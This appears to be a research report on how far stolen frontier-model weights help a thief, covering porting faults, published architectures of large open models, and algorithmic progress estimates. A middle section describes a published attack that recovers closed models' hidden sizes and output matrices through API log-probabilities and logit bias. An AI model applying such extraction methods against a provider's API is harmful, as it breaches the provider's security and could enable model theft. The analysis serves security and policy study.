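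Moonshot found "widespread" differences between its own service and others, and now publishes a set of tests for hosts, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. One test uses very long answers to catch cache and quantization faults that shorter benchmarks miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, or 240 processor-hours. Running it on all 7,680 candidates would take 1.8 million processor-hours, close to the 2.1 million that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, though on a different type of processor. The full set is therefore practical only for a few finalists.

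The tests also require a correct score for comparison. People who port public models usually have one. The vLLM project, for example, got 80.4 with its version of Llama 4 Maverick on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, where Meta had published 80.5. Someone who obtained a released model could compare it with published scores or the developer's own service, but with an unreleased model they might never know that a better version was possible.

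### The LessWrong estimates

*How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* is a discussion on the forum LessWrong about the theft of an unreleased frontier model with no public information about its design. The original poster wondered whether thieves would end up with "an inferior bizarro model". The answers are informal guesses without calculations.

One person points out that the tensors would have sizes and probably useful names, and that trying the standard activation functions wouldn't take long if every layer used the same one. They suspect that a wrong choice "might just work", and the Gemma faults support this for functions as similar as the two versions of GELU. They also doubt that pure brute force could recover the whole design. That doubt is right if every layer can be different, but much less convincing if the model has a regular pattern.

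Another person guesses that recovery could take between "many person-months and millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas the architecture contains. They expect most of that time to go to reinventing algorithms, and mention the effort Gemma required even though a paper and a faulty implementation were available.

The lower figure looks too high for a first working version of a familiar design, since the Mixtral community needed only a weekend. It's more plausible for a version that matches the original's quality. Two people found Gemma's eight faults in about a week, but they had several implementations to compare. The DSA fault lasted seven weeks even though DeepSeek had written the code itself. A model with several such features and no code could easily take months.

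The ports can't test the upper figure, because in every case someone had already described the operations. But millions of person-years seems far too high. A developer with 5,000 employees does 25,000 person-years of work in five years, most of it unrelated to architecture. Reinventing the design with the finished tensors as clues should take less effort than inventing it without them. A secret hash function might be an exception, because its constants could be arbitrary. Even then, a thief could train a replacement table, or leave the table out and accept a worse model.

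A third person replies that anyone who can steal the weights can "very likely" steal at least part of the code, and that the architecture then isn't too hard to work out. The person who gave the wide estimate also thinks theft of the weights alone is unrealistic. The port evidence supports the claim about the architecture, though demonstration code can be wrong. A developer's production code would be a better guide than DeepSeek's demo because the developer's own service depends on it.

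Ports can't show whether a thief would get the code, because that depends on security. A server that runs the model must have both the weights and a program to run them, although the program might be compiled and hard to read. A storage system for checkpoints might have only the weights. The millions of person-years would therefore be needed only if a thief got the weights without the code and the model used operations that no one outside the company had thought of, which is an unlikely combination.

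## How much of this is already public

The time a thief would need to understand a stolen model depends mostly on whether outsiders already know which operations the model performs. They know nearly all of the operations in open-weight models, because the developers publish the config and working code along with the tensors. They know very little about those in the leading closed models.

### Designs of the largest open models

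Raschka's gallery of open designs lists each model's size, attention type, mix of layers and cache size, with a diagram. The table shows part of what is public about four of the largest models released in 2026. Mistral Large 4's total is from Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

| Model | Released | Weights (total, active) | Attention layers | Less common features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 27 | 2.8T, 104B | 69 KDA, 24 MLA | Latent experts, attention residuals |
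| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 24 | 1.6T, 49B | 61 CSA or HCA | Hyper-connections, hash routing |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 29 | 1.05T, 52B | 72 MLA with DSA | Keys and values shared across layers |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 15 | 816B, 42B | 46 sliding-window, 16 global | Latent experts, no shared expert |

The public details go well beyond this table. For K3, SemiAnalysis lists the dimension in which the routed experts work (3,584, half the hidden size) and the activation function, SiTU-GLU, which the tensors wouldn't show. It also describes attention residuals, which combine results from different depths of the model.

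Some developers publish almost everything a header would show. Tencent's *Hy4 preview*, the card for the 770-billion-parameter model from August 2026, gives the hidden size (6,144), the number of layers (78), the width of the experts (2,048) and the number and length of the indexer's heads. Each routed expert has three matrices, which hold 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 = 37.7 million weights. The 256 routed experts in each of 77 layers hold 744 billion weights in total, so a reader can account for 97% of the model without opening a weight file.

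Developers follow each other's designs closely. In the same card, Tencent writes that DeepSeek and GLM inspired the model's architecture. Hy4 preview has the same hidden size, number of layers, number of experts and expert width as Z.ai's GLM-5, which came out six months earlier. Both models use eight routed experts and one shared expert per token, and compress keys and values to 512 numbers. But Hy4 preview has one dense layer where GLM-5 has three, and it adds an output gate and four residual streams, so the match doesn't suggest that Tencent reused Z.ai's weights.

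Outsiders often describe a new design within a day. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) records that he added Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on the days they came out, and Hy4 preview and Muse Spark Open a day later. Some took longer, such as Ant Group's Ling 3.0 Flash, which he added 19 days after its release.

### What large open models have in common

As of late November, the gallery's entries for 2026 include 44 models with at least 200 billion parameters, from more than 20 developers. All are MoE models. Of the 43 with a published figure for active parameters, 41 use between 2.9% and 7.1% of their weights for each token. The exceptions are NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, at 10%, and Cohere's Command A+, at 11.5%.

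The models differ more in their attention designs. The table groups them by how they store keys and values, and by how they reduce the computing resources that long texts require. Models that select or compress tokens may also use sliding windows.

| Method for long texts | MLA and variants | GQA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting or compressing earlier tokens | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Linear or recurrent layers | 5 | 3 | 8 |
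| Both of these | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sliding windows only | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Full attention in every layer | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | **23** | **21** | **44** |

38 of the 44 models use sparse, sliding-window, linear or recurrent layers. The six that don't are Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code, MiniMax M2.5 and M2.7, and Tencent's Hy3 preview. They all came out by June 12, and each of their developers has since released a larger model with more efficient attention. All 26 large models released after that date use at least one of the methods in the table.

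These counts overstate how many developers reached the same design independently. K2.6 and K2.7 Code have the same text architecture as K2.5, and Fireworks made its model Ember-1 by training K3 further. The gallery is also one person's selection, and three of the 44 entries list no licence. But the pattern doesn't depend on a few entries. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, a longer list covering 138 models of all years, includes three more large models, from Amazon, Tencent and the developer of GigaChat. Each combines GQA or MLA with at least one of the same methods.

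A thief who opened the files of an unknown frontier model would thus have a good first guess about its architecture. The model would probably be an MoE, with GQA or MLA and some more efficient form of attention in most layers. The guess would be less reliable for closed models, since all of this evidence comes from open ones.

### How fast designs spread

DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) is the best-documented case. DeepSeek (2025) introduced it in V3.2-Exp on September 29, 2025. The table gives the time from a technique's first publication to the release of later models that use it, rounded to whole months. The release dates come from Raschka.

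| Technique | First public | Later model | Released | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | September 29, 2025 | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 11, 2026 | 4 |
| | | Hy4 preview (Tencent) | August 28, 2026 | 11 |
| | | Mistral Large 4 | October 29, 2026 | 13 |
| | | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 4, 2026 | 13 |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | October 2025 | Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | July 22, 2026 | 9 |
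| | | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 27, 2026 | 9 |
| | | Ling 3.0 Flash (Ant Group) | August 4, 2026 | 9 |
| | | GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | August 26, 2026 | 10 |
| Constrained hyper-connections (mHC) | December 31, 2025 | DeepSeek V4 | April 24, 2026 | 4 |
| | | Motif 3 Beta (modified version) | July 21, 2026 | 7 |
| | | GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | August 26, 2026 | 8 |
| Heavily compressed attention (HCA) | April 24, 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base (Baidu) | November 5, 2026 | 6 |

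Sources differ slightly on some release dates, but a difference of a week doesn't affect the conclusions. Raschka's article on early 2026 releases dates GLM-5 to February 12. Mistral AI dates Large 4 to November 5, though its version number, 26.10, fits an October release.

Upstage, a South Korean company, released a 250-billion-parameter model with KDA five days before Moonshot released its own flagship with it. Moonshot had the advantage of inventing KDA and testing it first, but it had already published the method in its report on Kimi Linear, a much smaller model. KDA itself modified public work, and Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) trace its development from linear attention through DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet.

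DSA could spread quickly in part because a developer can add it to a model late in training. Z.ai added it at the end of GLM-5's mid-training, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the main adaptation stage used 20 billion tokens, about 2% of the 943.7 billion that DeepSeek used for V3.2. Z.ai then fine-tuned versions with and without DSA on the same data, and the two had equal training loss and benchmark scores. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, its version of K3 with DSA, only 100 days after K3.

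DeepSeek also made DSA easy to adopt. On the day V3.2-Exp came out, LMSYS's *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention* (2025) announced that SGLang, a widely used program for running models, supported it. DeepSeek described V3.2-Exp as an intermediate step towards its next architecture. Raschka, in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, argues that DeepSeek released it to get hosting software ready for the full V3.2. If so, DeepSeek wanted outsiders to learn the design, and rivals benefited from the same code.

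Tencent, Mistral and Moonshot released models with DSA after DeepSeek had already moved on to the compressed attention in V4. They were still months behind the newest published design, even with full access to it. Baidu took six months to release a model with one of V4's two types of compressed attention. Labs adopt some designs faster. Thinking Machines Lab used attention residuals in Inkling 2 Small less than four months after K3's release.

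Meituan, MiniMax, Alibaba and StepFun have each built their own form of sparse attention. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), the paper on Meituan's method, cites DeepSeek's reports on DSA and the GLM-5 report. Meituan used the method in its 1.6-trillion-parameter model in November. Including these versions would make the idea look more widespread than Raschka's count, which covers the 14 models that use DSA itself.

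The delays in the table are longer than the time needed to copy a design, because they also include months of training and testing. But the table includes only techniques that other developers wanted, and developers have to be convinced that a published design is worth the effort before they adopt it. Zyphra published compressed convolutional attention in October 2025, the same month as KDA, and ZAYA1-8B is still the only model in Raschka's list that uses it.

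### Closed flagships and limits on publication

No comparable inventory exists for the flagship GPT, Claude and Gemini models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these models' layer counts, hidden sizes, expert counts or attention designs. Google has disclosed a little more than the others. Its reports describe Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 as mixture-of-experts transformers, but that leaves nearly all the other details covered in the previous sections unknown.

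OpenAI used to publish much more about its models' architecture. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed the largest model's 96 layers, hidden size of 12,288 and 96 attention heads. The 2023 GPT-4 technical report gave no details of the architecture, not even the model's size, citing competition and safety.

Google has also become more careful about publishing research. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its review process and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. That is a significant wait given the delays in the table above, and it would have covered the whole period between DeepSeek's first release of DSA and Z.ai's adoption of it.

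These limits show that the companies value secrecy, but not that their architectures are unusual. A published layer count or number of active parameters would help rivals estimate what a model costs to run, even if every component were standard. OpenAI also left the training data and methods out of the GPT-4 report, so architecture was only one of the things it wanted to protect.

Raschka found that open-weight developers have also become less forthcoming, though this matters less for architecture. MiniMax released M2.5 in February 2026 without a detailed technical report, and Raschka didn't link to one until May. In the meantime, anyone could read the design from the config and code.

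Training data is much harder to recover from the weights. *Mistral Large 3*, an entry in the European Open Source AI Index's public database of model openness, records that Mistral published the weights but no information on the pretraining or fine-tuning data. Some developers do publish this information. Soofi S, a German-English model from July 2026, comes with a full description of its data mixture. But a developer can still keep its data private after publishing the weights, even though most of the architecture becomes very hard to hide.

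### What an open model reveals about its maker's closed models

OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released both open and closed models, and there is a reasonable case for treating the open ones as small copies of the closed ones. A company has already written and tested the software for its main models, so its engineers would save time by reusing the design. Google says it built its Gemma models from the same research and technology as Gemini.

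Open models are a biased sample of what a company knows, because the company chooses what to release. A company with a valuable secret architecture would have good reason to leave it out of an open model, where anyone could read it within a day. Open models show techniques that the company's engineers can use and that it doesn't mind sharing.

gpt-oss fits this description. OpenAI's model card presents it as building on GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose designs OpenAI had already published, and traces its alternating windowed and full attention to GPT-3. The other main parts, including GQA, experts, RoPE and learned attention sinks, were also in the public literature. So gpt-oss shows that OpenAI could build a capable model from public parts in 2025. It doesn't show that GPT-5, released the same week, had the same parts.

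Gemma has more unfamiliar features. Raschka calls Gemma 4 the first popular architecture in which he saw layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers, though he notes that the idea dates from a 2024 paper. The small Gemma 4 models also have per-layer embeddings. Both features save memory or computation on phones. Google had less reason to use them in a large model that runs in its data centres, so they are weak evidence about Gemini.

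Meta provides a better test because it has published two models of very different sizes. Muse Glimmer, from August 2026, has 29.6 billion parameters, and Muse Spark Open, from October, has 816 billion. Raschka lists the same attention design for both: gated GQA, scaleless QK-Norm, and three sliding-window layers with RoPE for every global layer with NoPE. Someone who had predicted the larger model's attention design from the smaller one's would have been right.

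They would have been wrong about the feed-forward networks. Glimmer is dense, while Spark Open has 256 latent experts per layer, which together hold about 98% of its weights. A small model may simply not need experts, so Glimmer's lack of them is poor evidence about a large model.

Attention can differ even between models that a company releases together. In March 2026, the Indian developer Sarvam released a 30-billion-parameter model with GQA and a 105-billion-parameter model with MLA on the same day. It can also change within a series. Z.ai used MLA in its GLM-5 series, replaced most of those layers with KDA in GLM-5.3-Flash, then returned to MLA and DSA throughout GLM-5.4. A shared name or release date is therefore weak evidence that two models have the same design, including for Muse Spark Open and Meta's closed models.

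### Hidden sizes from API outputs

Outsiders have recovered one precise detail of closed models, the hidden size, without access to the weights. Customers use these models through an API, a service that accepts text from a program and returns the model's output. Some APIs also return the log-probabilities of likely next tokens. In 2024, two groups, one led by Nicholas Carlini and one by Matthew Finlayson, showed that outsiders can work out the hidden size from these log-probabilities.

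The method relies on the output head, the matrix *W* that turns the model's final vector *h* into token scores. With a hidden size of *D* and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, *W* is *V* × *D*. For a prompt *x*, the vector of log-probabilities is

$$y(x) = W h(x) - c(x)\,\mathbf{1}$$

where *c* is a single number that makes the probabilities sum to one, and **1** is a vector of ones. Each output has *V* entries, often more than 100,000. But *h* has only *D* numbers, so all possible outputs lie in a space of at most *D* + 1 dimensions. If *D* is 1,024, then after 1,025 sufficiently varied prompts, every further output is a combination of the earlier ones.

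An attacker collects outputs for more than *D* prompts, stacks them into a matrix and counts its independent dimensions. Rounding makes the outputs slightly noisy, so the attacker gets this count by looking for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each direction.

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, far too few for the attack. But its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the score of any token. The attacker could add a large bias to a few tokens at a time to push them into the top five, then read their log-probabilities and subtract the effect of the bias. Repeating this for other tokens gave as much of the full output as the attacker needed.

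Carlini and colleagues recovered the output matrices of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 and found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. They recovered each matrix only up to an unknown linear transformation, because a change to the matrix can be offset by a change to the hidden vector it multiplies, leaving the output the same. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it, and estimated that recovering the model's full output matrix would cost under $2,000. Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size at about 4,096.

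OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI stopped customers from combining logit bias with log-probabilities in the way the cheap attack required. Carlini and colleagues had also described attacks that use only the token the model outputs, so the change made the method much more expensive but still possible. OpenAI's first reasoning models, released later in 2024, didn't return log-probabilities.

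Later work found more structure in the outputs of models that end with RMSNorm. RMSNorm gives the final vector a fixed length before the learned scale factors apply, apart from a tiny effect of the constant *ε*. Multiplying by the scale factors and the output matrix turns the sphere of possible vectors into an ellipsoid. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues proposed using this ellipsoid as a signature to identify which model produced an output. They extracted it from small models but judged extraction impractical for production models. An ellipsoid in *D* dimensions centred on zero has *D*(*D* + 1)/2 unknown coefficients, or about 8.4 million for a hidden size of 4,096.

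One can infer little about the rest of a model from its hidden size alone. Finlayson and colleagues noted that open models with a hidden size of 4,096 typically had about 7 billion parameters, though an MoE could have many more. In 2026, IBM's Granite 4.1 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters and an NVIDIA model with 120 billion all have that hidden size. Kimi K2.5 and K3 both have a hidden size of 7,168, but K3 has nearly three times as many weights and uses a different kind of attention in most layers.

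### Estimates from leaks and speed

Some claims about closed models come from leaks. In 2023, SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts per layer. OpenAI hasn't confirmed these figures. Even if they are right, they are for a model more than three years old and can't be used to check the design of its successors.

Outsiders also try to estimate a model's size from how fast it generates text. The processors read the active weights at every step, so a model with fewer active weights should usually be faster on the same hardware. In figures that Raschka cites from StepFun, Step 3.5 Flash generates 100 tokens per second with a context of 128,000 tokens, and DeepSeek V3.2 generates 33. Step 3.5 Flash is therefore about 3 times as fast, which is close to the 3.4 ratio between DeepSeek V3.2's 37 billion active parameters and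 its own 11 billion.

That match is partly luck, because Step 3.5 Flash also gains speed by predicting several tokens at once. But in Raschka's comparison of GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5, the two models run at quite similar speeds, though GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and M2.5 has 10 billion. Outsiders usually don't know what hardware a closed model runs on, what number format it uses or how many customers share each processor, so an estimate from speed could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

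## How much of a lead architecture accounts for

Knowing a closed model's architecture helps a rival only if the architecture is part of what makes the model better. Developers also differ in their data, training methods and computing power, which leave little trace in the tensor shapes. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed, and so far they have mostly done this with small models.

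### Three measures of a lead

A lead can be measured in time, training compute or serving cost. A lead in time is the number of months a rival needs to reach the leader's current level. A lead in training compute is how many times more compute the rival would need to train an equally good model today. A lead in serving cost is how much more the rival pays to answer the same request equally well.

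The first two can be converted into each other. Suppose two developers have the same computing power, but one has a secret technique that cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of *m*. If other improvements cut it by a factor of *g* every year, the rival reaches the leader's current level after

$$t = 12\,\frac{\ln m}{\ln g} \text{ months.}$$

A secret technique that halves the compute gives a lead of 7.6 months if *g* is 3, but only 2.8 months if *g* is 20, because a higher *g* means the whole field is improving faster.

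Serving cost doesn't convert in this way, because a model can be much cheaper to run without scoring any higher on a test.

### Ablation experiments

The most detailed attempt to divide past progress among particular techniques is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

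The team trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Researchers call this an ablation. The last column shows where each choice appears in a model's files.

| Modern choice | Alternative | Compute saving | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each part of a layer | RMSNorm after each part | 1.87× | Code, sometimes tensor names |
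| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67× | Training checkpoint |
| RoPE | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× | Config or code |
| SwiGLU, a gated feed-forward network | GELU | 1.17× | Tensors and config |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09× | Usually the tensors |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05× | Training checkpoint |

Modern components save less compute together than their separate savings would predict. The team built a "Retro" transformer that combined an older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate results predicts that the modern version should need 3.55 times less compute, but it needed only 1.33 times less, or 2.7 times less under a different reading of the training curves. The likely reason is that developers chose modern components to work together, so replacing just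 one raises the compute needed by more than that component's share of the total. A rival who copied one component from another developer's model might therefore gain more or less than its inventor measured.

The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the design that most language models used before 2017. An LSTM reads tokens one at a time and carries information forward in a memory of fixed size. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, so all the tested changes together came to less than 10×. For techniques it didn't test, the team used rough figures from other studies: 2× for MoE layers, about 1.6× for tokenizers and up to 3× for data. Multiplying these in brings the total to 76×, about 1/290 of the gain the team was trying to explain.

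### Two gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found a possible explanation when they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. In both designs, the loss *L* falls with training compute *C* along a curve of the form

$$L(C) = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent *α* was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM improves more slowly. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs *r* times as much, where

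$$r(C) = \left(\frac{A_{\text{LSTM}}}{A_{\text{trans}}}\right)^{1/\alpha_{\text{LSTM}}} C^{\;\alpha_{\text{trans}}/\alpha_{\text{LSTM}}\,-\,1}$$

With the fitted exponents, the gap scales with compute *C* to the power of about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap by about 2.4. Within the experiments, the gap grew from 7.9× at a high loss to 29× at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77×.

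The other gain that depends on scale comes from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that most extra compute go into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the study's formulas give about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens under the Kaplan rule, and about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens under the Chinchilla rule.

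At that budget, which represents 2023, the team's total divides as follows. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer trained by the Kaplan rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| **Total** | **3,360×** | |

Of the two gains that grow with scale, only the change from LSTM to transformer is architectural. A transformer trained by the Chinchilla rule can have the same layers as one trained by the Kaplan rule. A thief could count the model's parameters from the header, but would have to learn the number of training tokens elsewhere. The 3.7× figure also depends on the assumption that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022, which the team can't confirm for many models.

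The 352× figure is much less certain than the figures from the ablations. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* criticizes the study for extending its curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, if the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curve fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. The team also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The conclusion that two changes account for most of the total is more robust, because it holds in all the team's sensitivity tests.

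### What the study implies for closed models

All leading developers use the transformer today, so it gives none of them an advantage over the others. Gundlach and colleagues point out that measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline. A series of ever larger MoE transformers seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant 2× advantage when compared with an ordinary transformer. For a rival that already uses MoE transformers, the right baseline is the best public design, and most of the 3,360× disappears in that comparison.

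The 2.6× in the last row of the table is more relevant. It appears to combine the 1.33× from newer transformer components with the 2× for experts, so it is a rough estimate of what six years of public design work added to the 2017 transformer. The 2× for experts may be too low, since the Ant Group comparison described earlier found a saving of about 7×, which would raise the total to about 9×. A gain of 2.6× to 9× over six years is between 1.2× and 1.45× per year.

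This kind of study can't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has something better. It covers only published techniques up to 2023, and its mixture-of-experts figure comes from other papers. It leaves out linear and sparse attention, looped layers and reinforcement learning. A private design that improved faster with compute, as the transformer did compared with the LSTM, could be worth far more than 1.45× a year. It might also look unimpressive in a small experiment, so outsiders with little compute could miss its value even if they knew about it.

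Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that many past improvements have been scale-dependent. It treats this as weak evidence that past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones.

### Model recipes and data

In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of data directly, which Gundlach's team did not. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using different combinations of recipe and collection, with up to 10¹⁹ operations each. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

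Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51× a year, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24× a year. A recipe includes the optimizer, learning rate and initial weights as well as the architecture, so the architecture alone accounts for less than 1.24× a year. The recipe figure is within the range of 1.2× to 1.45× calculated above, although the two studies used different models and tests.

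The gains from data and recipes were mostly independent of each other. A fixed effect for the recipe plus one for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. If this holds for larger models, a rival without the original data could copy an architecture and get its benefit, but not the benefit of the data.

Patel and Han warn against reading their result as proof that model design matters little. They think model design helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, because it kept them stable and within memory limits. They say their own runs were too small to show many of these gains. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room for lower-quality text. Both effects would make architecture more important for frontier models than in their experiments.

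### Estimates of yearly progress

To convert these gains into months, we need *g*, the yearly rate of progress from all causes. Estimates from December 2025 differ by a factor of ten.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. They then assumed that the score *S* depends on training compute *F* as

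$$S = k \ln F + b$$

where *b* measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of one generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 per year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, every year.

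The uncertainty range is 1× to 50×, mostly because different Llama generations give different values of *k*. Using Llama 2 alone gives an estimate of 4×, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. The method also assumes that an improvement helps equally at every scale, which Gundlach's team disputes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem but didn't have enough data to test the assumption.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper picks a score on a benchmark index, finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measures how quickly that compute falls. The median over several scores is 16× a year, and a weighted average is about 60×. The author's forecast for the next year was 20×,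 with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The MIRI figure covers catching up to a level that someone has already reached. Followers can train on text written by the leading model (a form of distillation), learn from published methods, and know in advance that the goal is achievable. Ho's team excluded distilled models from its calculation and looked at the models advancing the frontier.

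The data are also thin. In the *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* results, one score gives a rate of 2× a year and another gives 30,000×. In the discussion below the post, Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. He withdrew that claim after a rerun without them gave 16× and 44×. He also objected that developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models use more compute on each answer, which training compute doesn't include. Those objections still apply, but he agreed that 3× is too low a rate for catch-up progress.

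Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI article is about 10× a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The table shows how many months of lead a secret technique would give at each rate if it cut training compute by a factor of two or seven.

| Yearly progress | Basis | Secret worth 2× | Secret worth 7× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | The 2024 estimate, 2012–2023 | 7.6 months | 21 months |
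| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 months | 13 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI article | 3.6 months | 10 months |
| 20× | Forecast in the MIRI post | 2.8 months | 7.8 months |
| 60× | Highest headline figure in the MIRI post | 2.0 months | 5.7 months |

If public architecture improves by 1.2× to 1.45× a year, a developer whose private architecture was a full year ahead would have a lead of one to two and a half months at an overall improvement rate of 6× a year, or about two to four months at 3×. This rough calculation is based on small models and public designs, and it leaves out serving cost. It would be wrong for a developer that had found another improvement as large as the transformer.

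### Better models with the same architecture

Another way to test how much architecture matters is to look at models that improved without changing it. Moonshot confirms, in statements that SemiAnalysis quotes, that Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code share one architecture. The three models came out within about five months of each other. A reader who had K2.5's header would learn almost nothing more about the design from the other two.

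The scores still rose considerably. SuanNi, in *Kimi K2.7 Code Goes Open*, lists the results of K2.6 and K2.7 Code on three coding benchmarks:

| Benchmark | K2.6 | K2.7 Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code Bench v2 | 50.9 | 62.0 | +11.1 |
| Program Bench | 48.3 | 53.6 | +5.3 |
| MLS Bench Lite | 26.7 | 35.1 | +8.4 |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* also reports that the new model uses about 30% fewer reasoning tokens. So further training alone improved the model's quality and shortened its reasoning.

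These gains are probably larger than the improvement in the model's general ability, because K2.7 Code specializes in coding and all three tests are about coding. Handy AI's *Model Drop* points out that only Moonshot reports results for Kimi Code Bench v2, the benchmark with the largest gain. These sources also don't report how much compute the extra training took, so we can't convert the scores into a compute saving. The comparison shows that this improvement didn't require a new architecture, but not how much a better architecture would have added.

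Z.ai similarly kept GLM-5's design for GLM-5.1. Soofi S, the German-English model, uses the design of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano but was trained from scratch on different data. A difference in scores between Soofi S and Nemotron 3 Nano couldn't come from the architecture, but it could come from the mix of languages, the amount of training or the fine-tuning as easily as from the quality of the data.

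Other developers have also reused existing architectures. Raschka lists a 30-billion-parameter research model from November 2026 that reuses the 48 layers of an older Qwen3 model, with a different tokenizer and optimizer. He included it for its report on data and training experiments. Fireworks made Ember-1 from Kimi K3 to get shorter reasoning.

The move to reasoning models is a larger example. Ho and Berg (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated that it was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it made answers more expensive. Ho and colleagues note that every model in their data that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A developer can turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model by training it further, which changes the values of the weights but needs no new tensors, so the header would look the same before and after.

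### The gap between open and closed models

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about four months. The closed developers' secrets, including their architectures, may not account for all of this lag. If computing power were equal and progress ran at 6× a year, four months would correspond to a factor of 1.8 in training compute.

But the lag reflects every difference between the two groups. The leading closed developers generally have more computing power, which widens the gap even if they have no secrets. They also have their own training data and fine-tuning methods. Open developers can narrow the gap by training on the outputs of closed models. Closed developers may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so the lag between releases can understate how far ahead they are. Public benchmark scores may also overstate the ability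 of whichever group tunes its models to them more.

The lag is still weak evidence against a very large secret advantage in architecture. If closed models had a private design that cut training compute to a seventh, open developers would have to make up most of that factor in some other way to stay within four months of them. They might do so through distillation. The Epoch AI article cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

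Stolen weights could also help a rival train its later models through distillation, even if the stolen model's architecture was entirely familiar. The rival could use the stolen model as a teacher, with unlimited requests and access to its full output probabilities. This requires running the model, so someone who had copied only the header couldn't do it.

### Banerjee's and RAND's positions

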